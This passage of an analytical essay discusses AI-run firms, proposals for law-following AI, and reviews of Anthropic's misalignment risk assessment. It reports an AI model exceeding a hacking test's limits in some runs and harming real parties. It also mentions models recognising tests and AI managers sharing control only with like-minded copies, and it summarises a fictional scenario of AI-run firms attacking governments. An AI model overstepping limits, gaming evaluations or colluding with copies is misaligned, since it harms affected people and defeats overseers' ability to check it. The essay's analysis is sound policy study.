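An AI-run firm might have few employees, and they might see little of what it was doing. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect socially harmful industries, which might once have struggled to attract people, to find competent AI workers easily. The A-corp could make internal dissent even rarer, because its AI manager would share control only with agents that had the same goals. Human founders also choose colleagues who agree with them, but an AI manager could staff a whole department with copies of itself.

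### Training an AI to refuse

O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents to be loyal to the people they work for only within the law, and to refuse illegal orders as a human employee might. They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen". They are most worried about governments, where such agents might follow unlawful orders that human officials would reject, and where legal immunity often protects the people who give the orders.

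Earlier legal scholars mostly assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code. O'Keefe and his co-authors think this is no longer necessary, because AI systems can read statutes and search for relevant cases, and future agents could consult a lawyer when the answer was unclear. They propose placing legal duties directly on AI agents and requiring developers to design agents that obey the law. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, identifies these direct duties as the proposal's central innovation, since an AI could owe them without gaining the full rights of a legal person.

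An AI manager that followed the law would refuse to bribe an official, hack a competitor or smuggle chips, which would rule out some of the most dangerous things an AI-run firm could do. It could still lobby for an export ban or build a data centre near a hostile state, because both are usually legal. A human employee might refuse a lawful order that seemed likely to start a war, but an AI trained only to follow the law would have no reason to refuse it.

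It also matters whose law the AI follows. An act that is legal in the firm's country may be a crime in the country it affects, and a government that wants a confrontation can change its own rules. O'Keefe and colleagues think that AI agents do not follow the law by default, but they leave open exactly when the law should require agents that do. The later *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), by O'Keefe, Winter and a larger group of colleagues, describes law-following AI as "plausibly desirable".

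### How far can outsiders trust the training?

No authority now certifies that an AI manager will obey the law. The nearest thing is a developer's own assessment of whether its models might pursue harmful aims, a problem researchers call misalignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe misalignment that appeared everywhere without anyone noticing. It also listed ways this could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believed, or misbehaving only in situations that were hard to find.

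In October, METR, a research group that evaluates AI risks, published its assessment of that argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version suggested to them that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

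If the risk is low mainly because models have limited ability, the review will become less reassuring as they improve. The review also concerned catastrophic harm, and a misleading letter to a trade ministry is far less serious than that. A favourable finding would therefore be weak evidence about whether a model would deal honestly with officials on a company's behalf.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to remove passages or stop publication but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

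Wider access let METR see evidence that it could not publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR could disclose the removal, but readers still had to trust its judgement of evidence they couldn't see.

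Training can also fail when a model's actions have real consequences. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of a hacking test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. The British testers had switched off its cyber safeguards and given it internet access, so this rate does not apply to ordinary use. But a firm that wanted an obedient AI manager might also remove safeguards.

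Human employees vary, so a company that gives a hundred of them an illegal order risks at least one reporting it. If each independently has a 3% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one will is about 95%. A hundred copies of one AI model, however, may all make the same choice. If they all refuse, the AI could be a stronger check than the staff it replaced, but if they all obey, there may be nobody left to object.

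### Citizens

After the Tea Act of 1773, American colonists in New York and Philadelphia made the East India Company's tea ships turn back, and in Boston they threw 342 chests into the harbour. They had no vote in Parliament, but they could refuse to buy, unload or pay. Their resistance stopped the sale but did not prevent conflict. Parliament closed Boston's port in response, and fighting began in 1775.

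Kulveit and colleagues argue that this kind of dependence has protected citizens even more than voting has. Governments need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so they have had reason to educate them and give them political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers and soldiers, who may refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Workers can strike, and consumers can boycott a company.

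If AI does most of the work, governments will collect more of their taxes from AI-run production and less from people's wages. If AI also runs the police and the army, fewer people will be able to refuse an order. Kulveit and his co-authors compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, whose governments can buy the loyalty of important groups and listen less to everyone else.

A government that got half its revenue from AI-run firms would have a stronger reason to fight for them. If the firms lost a foreign market, that could leave the government short of money, and ministers might treat a threat to the firms as a threat to the state. Citizens would still suffer from a war, but the government would need less from them to wage it.

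Arbel and colleagues reply that people will still be able to vote, and can elect governments that ban AI from critical industries or allow an A-corp to grow only if it has a good record. Governments can also tax A-corps and share the proceeds, for instance through a universal basic income. Arbel and colleagues argue that without A-corps, much of the wealth from automation might go to the few companies that own the technology.

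The AI industry's spending achieved little in the 2026 elections, which gives this reply some support. Norway is also encouraging, because it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But Norwegians still do most of their country's work, so Norway doesn't show what happens when a government barely needs its people's labour.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that voting would be enough. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI systems to advise them, draft their laws and interpret existing ones. Sharing out the wealth would help people pay their bills, but it would also make them dependent on the state, which could threaten to withhold the money. The disagreement is partly about timing, because voters who act while their government still needs them have more than one way to influence it.

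### A company that needs nobody

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, describe what might happen if a company no longer depended on any of these groups. They present several fictional scenarios in which nearly all humans die, none of which they consider inevitable. One begins with robotics companies whose machines can mine materials and build more machines without outside help.

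Governments feel threatened, but their legislatures split along party lines and pass no rules. The companies ask permission to help defend their countries and don't get it. Some employees start to trust their employer more than their government. Those who disagree resign, so the remaining staff become steadily more hostile to the state. Competing companies begin to sympathise with one another.

Foreign spy drones then enter one company's site. The company destroys them and, without permission, attacks drone facilities in the country that sent them. Its own government sends in law enforcement, and the executives respond with a secret cyberattack on their government, hoping to increase support for war with the foreign country. The government traces the attack and uses military force. Other robotics companies become frightened and start fighting their own governments, until one releases a biological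 weapon that kills most of humanity.

AI had not taken over most AI research by the end of 2025, so the story's first date has already proved wrong. Critch and Tsimerman give no probability for the story, which depends on many separate things going wrong. Its account of staff is more plausible than its ending. Staff can warn the public about a company by resigning, but this also removes the people most likely to object to its next decision.

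The scenario also requires the firm to be more self-sufficient than any chartered company was. The East India Company needed sailors, soldiers, Indian bankers and buyers in London. A robotics firm would have to replace its workers and also the chip factories, toolmakers and power companies that supply it. Until then, those suppliers could still stop the firm by refusing to sell to it.
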